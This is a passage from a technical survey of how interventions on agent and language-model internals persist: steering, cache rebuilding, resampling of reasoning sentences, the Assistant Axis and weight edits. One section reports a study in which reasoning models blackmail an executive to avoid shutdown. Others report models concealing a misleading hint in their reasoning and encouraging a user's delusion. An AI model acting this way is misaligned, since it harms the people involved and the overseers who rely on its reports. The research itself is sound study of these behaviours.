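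They also changed the weights to make plans reach further. The agent had trained on small boards, and on larger ones the activity faded before the two ends of a plan could meet. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve winding levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, compared with 15 × 15 before. Larger multipliers could leave it stuck on a wrong path. This result shows what limits the agent's planning but does not show where it stores a particular plan.

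### Near and distant moves

Two boxes may have to pass through the same square at different times and in different directions. If the plans for both boxes were in competing channels, the earlier one would erase the later one. The agent avoids this by keeping moves up to about 10 steps ahead in the competing short-term channels and moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead in long-term channels, which don't compete.

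Suppose one box will soon move right through a square and another will later move down through it. At that square, the short-term "right" channel is active and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term channel stores the later "down" move. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the "down" move transfers to the short-term "down" channel.

Editing a long-term channel may therefore have no effect until the earlier move is over. This case resembles the corridor's goal unit, but with a delay that the researcher can predict from the mechanism.

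### A plan written in once

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues used the growth mechanism to make the agent prefer a longer route. In a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7, they wrote both paths into the agent's starting state, leaving out the last two squares before the target, and let the network complete them. The longer path arrived with a stronger signal and suppressed the shorter one. When they left three squares missing on the longer path and two on the shorter, the agent preferred the shorter one.

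This is the best evidence in these studies that stored contents can determine a route without further editing. It also fits the earlier suggestion that edits to a single square fail because the rest of the state contradicts them, since the researchers supplied nearly the whole route. But the test used only one specially built level, and the researchers wrote in both routes, so it doesn't show how often a written plan would persist against one the agent had formed itself.

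The agent also shows no preference for short paths as such, although training penalised every step. It takes the first path that connects strongly, which is usually the shorter one because plans grow at a limited speed. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues argue that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues an objective of its own through internal reasoning. The 2024 study had tentatively concluded that the agent does not explicitly search by comparing the values of several plans, because the study's probes found no such values. According to the later paper, the strength of a path's activity plays a similar role.

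Under either description, the path channels hold a plan but not its goal. The targets appear in every observation, and the network starts new path segments from them at every step. This would explain why the agent can drop an edited route and still finish the level. The eight channels that mark objects are the natural candidates for where the goal is held, but the researchers did not score edits to them as a group.

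The main findings held up in four more DRC agents from separate training runs. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend plans, and most showed clear competition between directions. The researchers still can't explain how the agent chooses when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan.

A network with a different design may not store its plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also trained a network without recurrent memory, and a probe predicted its future box moves about as well as in the DRC. That network has to work out its plan again from each new observation, so a one-off edit could affect later moves only by changing the board. Being able to predict a move 50 steps ahead with a probe is therefore no evidence that the network stores it between steps.

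### An earlier case: the maze and the cheese

Two years before the path-channel study, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal instead of a plan. Their agent was trained to reach a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always within a 5 × 5 area in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

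The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16 × 16 grid. The researchers found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry the cheese's location, along with some other information that affects the agent.

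Next, the researchers removed the cheese and set one of the layer's 32,768 values to 5.5. The value was in channel 55, at the position where they wanted the agent to go. In many mazes, the agent went to that area. The agent chooses each move from the current image alone, so the edit had to stay in place throughout.

They measured success by the probability of each correct step along the direct path to the chosen square. For a path of t steps with probabilities π₁, …, πₜ, the score is the geometric mean:

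P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t).

In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a weaker edit to all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the chosen square gave a higher score than either edit.

These scores don't measure how often the agent arrives. If every step of a 20-step path had probability 0.647, the agent would follow it without a mistake about once in 6,000 attempts, although it could still arrive after recovering from mistakes. The average can also hide a decisive wrong turn. A 10-step path with nine certain steps and a probability of only 0.013 at the one junction also scores about 0.647. A researcher would need to run the edited agent and count arrivals to know where it ends up.

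### Why real cheese worked better

Mini and colleagues concluded from the shortfall that other parts of the network also track the cheese. Editing 11 channels worked better than editing one, which fits this view. Moving the cheese changes every component that responds to it, whereas the edit leaves the rest of the network as it would be with no cheese in the maze.

The form of the edit could also explain some of the gap. Real cheese produces a pattern of values in each channel, but the researchers replaced that pattern with a single value whose strength they had tuned by hand. It would help separate the two explanations to copy the full pattern for all 11 channels from a run with cheese on the chosen square, then score the same paths. If the copied pattern worked as well as real cheese, the 11 channels would be enough; otherwise, the missing influence would have to come from elsewhere.

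Real cheese is also a better standard than a perfect score of 1, because the agent is also drawn to the top-right corner and doesn't always go to the cheese. The edits worked less well the further the chosen square was from the path to that corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the number of steps from the junction to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. So the 11 channels help specify where the cheese is, but other features of the maze help determine whether the agent goes there.

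Steering gave similar results. The researchers subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing the resulting vector from the activations during a run made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector instead did not make the agent more likely to go for it. This suggests that the vector mostly carries information about the cheese's presence and location to the rest of the network, and does not set how strongly the agent pursues it. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

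Edits can also be learned instead of made by hand. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes probes that read an agent's current subgoal in a grid world, and a small trained controller that changes activations between layers so that the agent pursues a chosen subgoal. A learned edit could come closer to the effect of real cheese, but it may also work through a route that the network doesn't normally use, as Liu and Chen found with optimised directions.

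## Following an intervention through a long generated text

The effects of an edit to the Sokoban agent could last on the board and in the agent's recurrent state. Similarly, the effects of an edit to a language model could last in the text it has written so far and in the key-value cache.

In an ordinary run, the text determines the model's whole state. The weights are fixed, so the same tokens always produce the same keys and values in the cache. If a researcher deletes the cache and runs the model over the same text again, the next-token probabilities are the same, apart from rounding errors.

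An intervention breaks this link. Suppose a researcher steers the model for one sentence and then stops. That sentence may differ from the one the model would otherwise have written, and it stays in the input. The cache now also holds keys and values that an unsteered run over the same sentence would not produce. In the corridor example, changing the text corresponds to repainting the sign on the wall, and changing the cache corresponds to overwriting the stored goal g.

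What an intervention shows about a component depends on how its effect lasts. If the effect lasts only through the generated words, anything else that produced the same words would have had the same later effect. An effect that lasts through the cache means the model has stored something that a reader of the text can't see.

### Rebuilding the cache

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated the two routes. They built a steering direction by subtracting a model's average activations on passages about negative states, such as dread, from its average on passages about positive ones, such as relief. They added this direction at the model's middle layer. Each session went as follows:

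1. Draw two meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and pick one at random as the steered zone.
2. Tell the model twelve times that it is in one of the zones, six times for each, and ask for a few sentences about the place. Steer only during the turns about the steered zone.
3. Stop steering and ask the model to choose a zone.
4. Measure its preference using the original cache, which still holds the steered states.
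5. Run the model over the same text without steering to build a new cache, and measure the preference again.

The measure is the choice margin,

m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone).

Because the researchers chose the steered zone at random, the average margin without steering should be zero. The average margin with the rebuilt cache therefore measures the effect through the text, and the original average minus the rebuilt one measures the effect through the hidden states. If the averages were 2 with the original cache and 1.5 with the rebuilt one, the text would account for 1.5 and the altered cache for 0.5.

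In 300 sessions with OLMo-2-32B, both parts tended to rise with steering strength. Steering in the opposite direction during the rebuild could reverse the model's preference, although the text still described the steered zone more favourably.

This design does not show whether the altered cache has an effect of its own or only amplifies text that matches it. Berg and Kaiser therefore ran a second version in which the model wrote all twelve passages without steering. They then steered only while the model processed the finished text to build the cache, so the text was the same at every steering strength. The hidden-state effect was about as large as before.

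In one of these sessions, the margin was 1.78 with an unsteered cache and 3.53 with a cache built under full-strength steering. The odds in favour of the steered zone rose from about 6:1 to about 34:1. The model chose that zone both times, so counting choices alone would have shown no effect.

### Seven models and two exceptions

Five of the seven models showed a robust hidden-state effect. In OLMo-2-32B, random directions of the same size had much smaller effects, which were centred near zero. Berg and Kaiser also tested directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, and these had smaller effects than the main direction in all five models.

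Steering might just make a label more likely to appear in any answer, so as another control the researchers asked which zone the model would avoid. The effect changed sign in every model that had shown one, as expected if the altered cache carries favourable or unfavourable information about the zone.

The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. When the researchers combined the two questions into one score, the main direction beat the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models, but the count would have been different if they had asked only one question. In Qwen3-32B, the result came entirely from the question about avoiding a zone. In Gemma-3-27B, the effect shrank at the highest strengths, and the model tended to turn against a steered zone whichever way the steering pointed.

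The effect appeared even without any description, when each turn contained only the zone's label and an empty reply. In that setting, it was larger than the effect of any of the 24 random directions in every model except Gemma-3-27B. In the three models tested with passages about a visit by someone called Maya, the effect stayed about the same size. The altered states therefore seem to store something about the zone, regardless of who is visiting it.

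To find where the cache holds this information, the researchers combined keys from a steered run with values from an unsteered one, and vice versa. Keys determine how much attention a token receives, and values determine what it passes on. Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, values did in Qwen3-14B, and both contributed in OLMo-2-32B. So a researcher can't rely on patching the same part of the cache in every model.

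An altered cache also matters only if later computation uses it. Checkpoints from four training stages of OLMo-2-32B received the same transcripts and steering. The hidden-state effect was small in the base model and grew mainly during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### Long answers

These experiments steered the model through half a conversation, then measured a single choice about what they had steered. The cache may carry much less of the effect in other settings. *VERS* (2026) describes a method that adds a vector at the paragraph breaks of a reasoning model's answer, about 36 times per answer. The researchers ran the model over the same 789 answers with and without the vectors, for 1.93 million tokens in total.

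About 1% of the tokens came directly after a steered break, and steering changed the probabilities of those tokens by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and it changed their probabilities very little.

The two results are compatible. Berg and Kaiser steered far more of the text, and they asked about exactly what the steering had altered. A large change at a few decisive tokens could also barely affect an average over nearly two million.

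Holding the text fixed also stops small changes from building up. The answers in *VERS* had about 2,400 tokens each. If the altered cache had just a 0.1% chance of changing each token, at least one token would change in about 91% of answers. Most such changes would be harmless, but one could lead to different reasoning from that point on. To find out how often that happens, a researcher would have to regenerate the text from both caches.

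### One steered token

Either route could explain Zhu and Zhu's finding that steering a single token often keeps much of the effect of continuous steering. In one example, they steered only the last token of a harmful request, and the model began its answer with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. The text route could easily explain this, because a refusal naturally follows that word.

It is less obvious that the generated text carries the steering's effect in the answer-format tasks, because the reasoning before the answer need not mention the format. The steering may have made the model write something about the format early on, but the steered token's keys and values also stay in the cache, where the model could still use them when it writes the answer.

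Zhu and Zhu provide a calculation that makes the cache route plausible. Suppose continuous steering adds a direction with strength λ at several tokens, and a later token gives token i an attention weight aᵢ. Steering only token j has roughly the same effect on what an attention head reads if its strength is

β = λ · (Σᵢ aᵢ) / aⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the tokens that continuous steering would have changed. With λ = 0.1 and attention weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, steering only the last token would need a strength of 0.1 × 10/4 = 0.25. The match is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. In a test against steering at 128 tokens, the predicted strength gave the closest match of those tried.

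This holds for one head at one moment, when the text is the same in both cases. It doesn't guarantee the same behaviour over a whole answer, because continuous steering also changes what the model computes at each later token.

The formula also shows that a one-token edit may need to be strong. The researchers chose the strength separately for each duration, from candidates up to ten times the average length of an activation. The finding that one token is enough therefore doesn't mean that a small disturbance is enough. They also made the model always pick its most likely token, so each prompt had only one answer, and a slight change in the first word could switch the entire response.

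Rebuilding the cache would show which route carries the effect. After steering the last prompt token, a researcher could save the first 20 words of the answer and continue from four combinations of words and cache:

| Opening words | Cache | What the continuation shows |
|---|---|---|
| From the unsteered run | Built without steering | Normal behaviour |
| From the steered run | Rebuilt without steering | Effect of the words alone |
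| From the unsteered run | Built with the prompt token steered | Effect of the altered cache alone |
| From the steered run | Original | Both effects together |

If the separate effects of the words and the cache don't add up to their combined effect, the two interact, and there is no single correct way to divide the combined effect between them. Berg and Kaiser tested for this interaction and detected it in only three of seven models, where the hidden-state effect differed by 11% to 16% between steered and unsteered text.

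### Recovery while the steering continues

Steering can also lose its effect while it is still being applied. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature at every generated token. They adjusted the steering strength until a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model scored the attempts and counted a new attempt wherever the text explicitly started over.

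In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while researchers steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a more relevant explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75.

Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% its last attempt scored higher than its first. The four smaller models improved in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, no model started again in 7,892 responses.

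To find components involved in the recovery, McKenzie and colleagues then compared prompts paired with their own answers and prompts paired with answers to other questions, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Ablating all 26 during steering lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, or about 49 fewer recoveries in a similar number of responses. Ablating random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original. The first attempts scored about the same with and without the 26 features, so the ablation hadn't simply made the steering more disruptive.

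So these features contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happened without them. About half of the features were more active on irrelevant text and the rest on relevant text, and ablating either group alone reduced recovery. That doesn't fit the idea that the features simply detect when the text has gone off topic.

Irrelevant words in the input are enough to trigger a correction, even without steering. The researchers took the opening of steered, off-topic answers and gave it to the same model without steering, as if the model had written it. The model started again in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts improved the answer. Under steering, it started again in 2% to 3% of cases in a matched comparison, and about 50% of attempts improved the answer. Continued steering therefore makes corrections both rarer and less successful.

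A further test looked at what keeps the answer on topic after the correction. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 recoveries and compared three kinds of steered text:

| Text | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Steered from the start | 8.7 |
| Steered after a relevant, unsteered opening | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

A relevant opening of the same length produced just under half of the improvement. The researchers suggest that the wording of the correction may provide better context than an ordinary opening, or that the act of correcting engages other internal mechanisms. Selection could also explain part of the gap, because the 447 cases were all recoveries, which by definition had improved, while the continuations in the middle row were not selected for success.

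### When effects last

Steering a single token can redirect a whole answer, yet a model steered at every token sometimes returns to the question. This difference probably depends largely on whether the steered text fits the prompt. Zhu and Zhu steered towards refusing harmful requests, writing politely or using a certain answer format, and once such a response begins, the rest of the input need not conflict with it. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately chose features unrelated to the question, so the steered text kept conflicting with the question, which remained in the input.

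Similarly, a single edit was enough to determine which of two equally good routes the Sokoban agent took, but the agent abandoned a pointless detour once the editing stopped. A refusal and a helpful answer may be like the two routes, each continuing on its own once started, while an answer about body positions may be more like the detour. This is only an interpretation, since the two studies used different models and measures.

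Recovery is also far from automatic, since more than nine in ten steered responses contained no explicit restart. The true recovery rate may be higher, because the scoring missed answers that returned to the subject without an explicit restart. Adding an instruction to stop and return to the subject after going off topic raised explicit recovery in Llama-3.3-70B from 3.8% to 14.8%, so how long an intervention lasts depends on the prompt as well as the component.

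### Which sentences change the outcome

If much of an intervention's effect passes through the generated text, a researcher needs to know which parts of the text matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured this for single sentences in a model's written reasoning. For a given sentence, they generated 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 that restarted just before it, so that the model wrote a different sentence in its place. They then compared the final answers.

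Often T says nearly the same thing as S, which reveals little about whether S mattered. The researchers therefore kept only rollouts in which T differed enough in meaning, judged by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. The importance of S is

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A) ],

where A is the final answer with S in place and A′ is the answer with T instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL[P ‖ Q] is the sum over answers of P · log(P/Q), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the model is right 80% of the time with S and 40% of the time without it, the importance is 0.4 · log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

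Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 solutions of hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt influenced the final answer most, ahead of those that recalled facts or did calculations.

A method that used less compute gave a different ranking. When the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, calculations seemed to matter most. This method can't measure the effect of a plan that the model has yet to carry out.

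In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three. Its chances of ending with the right answer fell over sentences 6 to 12. In sentence 13 it planned to convert the number to decimal first, and its chances rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point did not reveal this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

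The researchers also connected important sentences to components. Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones about plans, doubts and checks. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones. In another test, they blocked all later attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results agreed with those from resampling in 19 of 20 solutions, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20.

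Blocking attention to a sentence and resampling it will probably give somewhat different results, because blocking keeps the later text fixed and measures the sentence's direct influence on it, while resampling includes everything that follows from writing a different sentence. Blocking also puts the model in a state it doesn't normally reach.

### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence may have little effect if the model writes the same thing a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures resilience, which reflects how many removals it takes before an idea stops returning. Suppose sentence 10 proposes checking a result. The researcher resamples from that point, and the proposal returns in sentence 14. Resampling from sentence 14 brings it back in sentence 20, but resampling from sentence 20 does not bring it back again. The idea's resilience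 score is 2 because it returned after two removals.

They also defined a stricter measure of importance that uses only the rollouts in which the idea never returns:

importance⁺⁺(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(A) ].

Ordinary importance scores can understate the role of a resilient idea, because the model may produce the idea again after it is removed. Ablating one attention head can similarly understate that head's role if a backup head takes over.

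Macar and colleagues tested four reasoning models in a fictional office. Each model handles a company's email and learns that an executive who is about to shut the model down is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 runs per model that ended in blackmail and resampled each sentence 100 times.

The ordinary measure rated all kinds of sentences about equally important, but the stricter one showed differences between them. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four removals, the fewest of any kind, and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. The sentences about survival therefore did little to cause the decision, even though they seem to state its motive.

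This result concerns only the text the model wrote. An internal component could still bias the plan towards survival directly, without acting through the sentence that mentions survival. Macar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't treat their finding as proof that self-preservation plays no part. Testing for such a direct effect would require intervening on the component and then regenerating the rollouts.

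A sentence can also predict the outcome without affecting it much. In a separate experiment, a model decided whether to interview job applicants. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it gave that answer 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

### Replacement sentences

The choice of replacement affects the result as much as it does in ablation. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote some by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's other runs. Most of these sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point in its reasoning had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether.

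The researchers conclude that a sentence the model didn't write often doesn't fit the surrounding text, so the model ignores or overrides it. This pattern didn't hold on mathematics problems, where handwritten sentences left the next few lines of reasoning unaffected in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for the model's own sentences. In the maze study described earlier, a single handwritten sentence naming a move also often changed the agent's choice. Handwritten edits can therefore work, but a null result from one is weak evidence that an idea has no influence.

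### A cause that is no longer there

The same method can show how the text preserves the effect of something no longer present. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, for example that a professor favoured answer B. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised how often the model chose the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each question they selected a run that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint.

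They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first i sentences of the reasoning, and let the model finish 100 times. The model processed those sentences afresh, so the cache held nothing from the hint. The hinted answer still became more common as i increased, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. In the full set of runs, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint.

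Part of that increase would occur without any hint. The researchers had picked runs that ended in the hinted answer, and in any run the probability of the final answer has to climb from its starting value to nearly 1. A better comparison would use runs that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

The procedure also works for an internal intervention. A researcher could steer a component, keep the first i sentences the model wrote, rebuild the cache without steering and generate many endings. Comparing these with endings generated from the original cache would show, for each i, how much of the effect comes from the text so far and how much still depends on the altered states in the cache. The runs should be a random sample of all steered runs, including those in which the steering failed.

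## Traits that last across conversations and further training

A new conversation starts without the text or key-value cache of the last one. If a language model is helpful and even-tempered in both, those traits must come from the weights or from something the conversations share, such as the developer's instructions. The traits may still shift during a long conversation, and further training can change them in all later conversations.

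### The Assistant Axis

Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pre-training on a large body of text teaches it to write in the voice of many different characters. Post-training then teaches it to answer as one of them, a helpful AI assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in activation space that measures how close a model is to this default character. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and built the direction as follows:

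1. Choose 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and write five sets of instructions for each.
2. Ask the model the same 240 questions under each set of instructions, which gives 1,200 answers per role. Collect another 1,200 answers from the model as itself.
3. Have a second language model judge how fully each answer plays its role, and drop the answers that don't.
4. Average the activations over all the tokens in a role's remaining answers to get one vector per role.
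5. Subtract the average of the role vectors from the average for the default Assistant.

The Assistant Axis is a difference of means, so it may partly reflect something else, such as differences in style. As a check, the researchers ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the role vectors alone. The leading direction ordered the roles similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant lay close to one end of this direction, although the analysis had not used its answers. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in every model.

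The axis also has causal effects. The researchers told the models to act as a debugger, a lawyer or another role close to the Assistant, then steered them away from the Assistant end. Without steering, Qwen still gave its own name when asked, but after being steered it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

### Drift over many turns

Lu and colleagues had three other language models play the user to see how a model's position on the axis changes. Each simulated user held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed within the Assistant's usual range in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed them on whether AI is conscious. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

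Lu and colleagues then turned each of about 15,000 user messages per model into a vector that represents its meaning. These vectors explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position.

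If so, the model resembles the corridor agent that reads its goal from a sign at every step. But the two percentages aren't enough to show this, because the researchers did not use the previous position as a predictor. The low figure for movement is also less informative than it looks, because even if the latest message alone determined each reply's position, the movement between two replies would depend on the earlier message too. And when a user sends several similar messages in a row, most of the movement between replies is noise. A more direct test would be to send the same message after two different conversations and compare the positions of the replies.

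Longer sessions provide some evidence that the text maintains the drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, although Lu and colleagues' models had stayed in range through 15 turns of coding. Compaction, which shortens the earlier conversation to save space, did not reliably remove the drift. Since the model rebuilds its cache from the shortened text, any remaining drift must come through that text. Inserting one short exchange of about 78 tokens before the test question largely restored the usual Assistant manner. This also worked on models that had hardly drifted, so it probably resets a model's manner whatever caused the change.

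### Keeping activations within a range

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which changes a model's activations only when they fall too far from the Assistant end. If v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest value allowed, the edit is

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

When τ is 5, the edit adds 3v to the activations if h·v is 2 and changes nothing if h·v is 6. Setting τ at the 25th percentile of h·v across 912,000 answers gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful behaviour and preserving ability.

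Capping helped only when applied at several layers together. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, at every token. With these settings, the models did about as well as before on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The paper's main figure for capping, a drop of nearly 60% in harmful answers, comes from prompts that assigned the model a harmful character from the start, so it doesn't measure drift over a conversation.

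The evidence on drift comes from three replayed conversations. In one, a user became convinced that they were uncovering a new kind of mind, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. With capping, Qwen hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In the other two, a lonely or distressed user grew attached to the model. Without capping, Qwen and Llama each encouraged the user's withdrawal from other people, but they suggested contact with others when capped.

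These replays used the user's original messages, but a user who had received the capped replies might have written something else. Capping was also applied throughout, so the replays do not test whether its effect lasts after it stops. A researcher could test this by capping only the first five turns, then letting a simulated user respond freely for another ten.

### Does the axis fix the trait?

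Steering and capping show that the axis affects how a model behaves, but a model's position on the axis leaves much of its behaviour undetermined. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model one of 275 roles in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant end, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often. Distance from that end therefore indicates that the model has left its default character without identifying the character that replaced it.

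The axis is therefore a poor match, by Woodward's test of proportionality, for a trait such as willingness to cause harm, and a better match for whether the model speaks as an AI assistant at all. Even then, the axis may not capture the whole persona. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line is probably too simple a description, and that the weights may encode parts of the persona that never show up clearly in the activations.

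Other components can move a model along a similar axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built one from the difference between Assistant and role-play activations, but used it only for measurement. Steering individual sparse autoencoder features switched the model between Assistant and role-play, and shifted its activations along the axis in the matching direction. Some of that shift could occur simply because the added vector partly overlaps with the axis, but the replies changed as well. The axis may therefore summarise the combined effect of many features. If so, capping activations along it would control the total effect without identifying which feature had changed.

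### Where conversations between models settle

When two models talk to each other, no human steers them back to a task. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They turned every reply into a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected how the models talked more than what they discussed.

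Copies of the same model started from a shared opening statement and moved towards a region characteristic of that model. To measure how separate these regions were, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour, then divided it by the spread of the model's own final replies. Every model scored above 1, which they took as a sign of separation. But the score cannot fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of each set. Two identical sets would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2.

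The repeated runs are better evidence. Selected debates ended in comparable regions with three different random seeds. The models also separated when the researchers gave both copies a neutral role instead of opposite sides, so the regions are not just a product of the debate format.

Different models pulled on each other unequally. If s_A and s_B are the end points that models A and B reach with their own copies, and m is where A ends up when talking to B, the pull on A is

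α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖².

The score is 0 if A ends no closer to B's usual end point along the line between them, and 1 if it moves all the way there. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same.

These results show that long-run behaviour is stable, but they don't identify which components cause it. All the measurements are of the models' text, and many different internal arrangements could produce the same text. Comparing Claude Haiku with GPT-4.1 nano changes the whole network at once, so any difference in behaviour could come from any part of it.

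The model may have no component that represents the final state, because a small bias at each step could be enough to produce it. Ko and Geiping cite an earlier case from Anthropic in which copies of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the tone would be almost seven times as strong after 20 replies.

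The study also did not test whether these regions are attractors, meaning states that a system returns to after a disturbance. A researcher could pair Claude Haiku with itself, replace one copy with another model for five turns, and then put the original back. If the conversation returned to Claude Haiku's usual region, the term would fit. In an open model, the researcher could test a component in the same way by steering it for five turns and then stopping.

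### Edits that outlast their effect

Further training changes a model's weights, and might be expected to remove an edit whose effect it reverses. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they found a direction d associated with brief answers and strengthened it permanently. If W is a set of weights that writes to the model's main activation vector, the edit is

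W′ = W + a·d(dᵀW).

The term dᵀW gives the component of those weights' output along d, so setting a = 0.2 makes that component 20% stronger and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers then trained the edited models further, using either supervised fine-tuning, which trained them to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a separate model rated highly.

The results for the model SOLAR-10.7B were especially clear. The prompts asked for very brief summaries, and the table gives the average answer length.

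| Version of SOLAR-10.7B | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|
| Original | 126.5 |
| Edited | 72.1 |
| Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | 128.2 |
| Edited, then reinforcement learning | 74.5 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the answers were as long as they had been before the edit. Yet the edit was almost untouched. Glass and colleagues measured how much of the original strength along d had returned:

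ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖).

If the strength was 10 originally, 12 after the edit and 11.9 after fine-tuning, ρ would be 0.05. In the brevity experiments with supervised fine-tuning, ρ was never more than 0.001. Across all 20 runs, which included experiments on a second behaviour, training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit. Training changed the weights along d about 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but most of that change did not cancel what the edit had added.

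SOLAR's recovery has another possible explanation. Supervised fine-tuning might have lengthened its answers even without the edit, in which case the edit could still be shortening them. The control for answer length covered only reinforcement learning. For the second behaviour, refusing harmful requests, unedited models were also given supervised fine-tuning as a control. The edit cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and supervised fine-tuning brought it back to 61%. Unedited models refused 94% of the time after the same training, so most but not all of the edit's effect had gone.

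The corridor agent shows how an edit can survive without its effect. Suppose an edit changes the agent's rule to m = sign(g + 3 − x), so that an agent with goal 5 stops at 8. Further training then adds another term:

m = sign(g + 3 − 3 − x).

The agent stops at 5 again, although the edit is still in place. Someone who checked only for the +3 would wrongly predict that it stops at 8. Removing the +3 would now send the agent to 2, so the edit still affects where it stops. If training had instead built a new route that bypasses the edited part, removing the +3 would not change where the agent stops.

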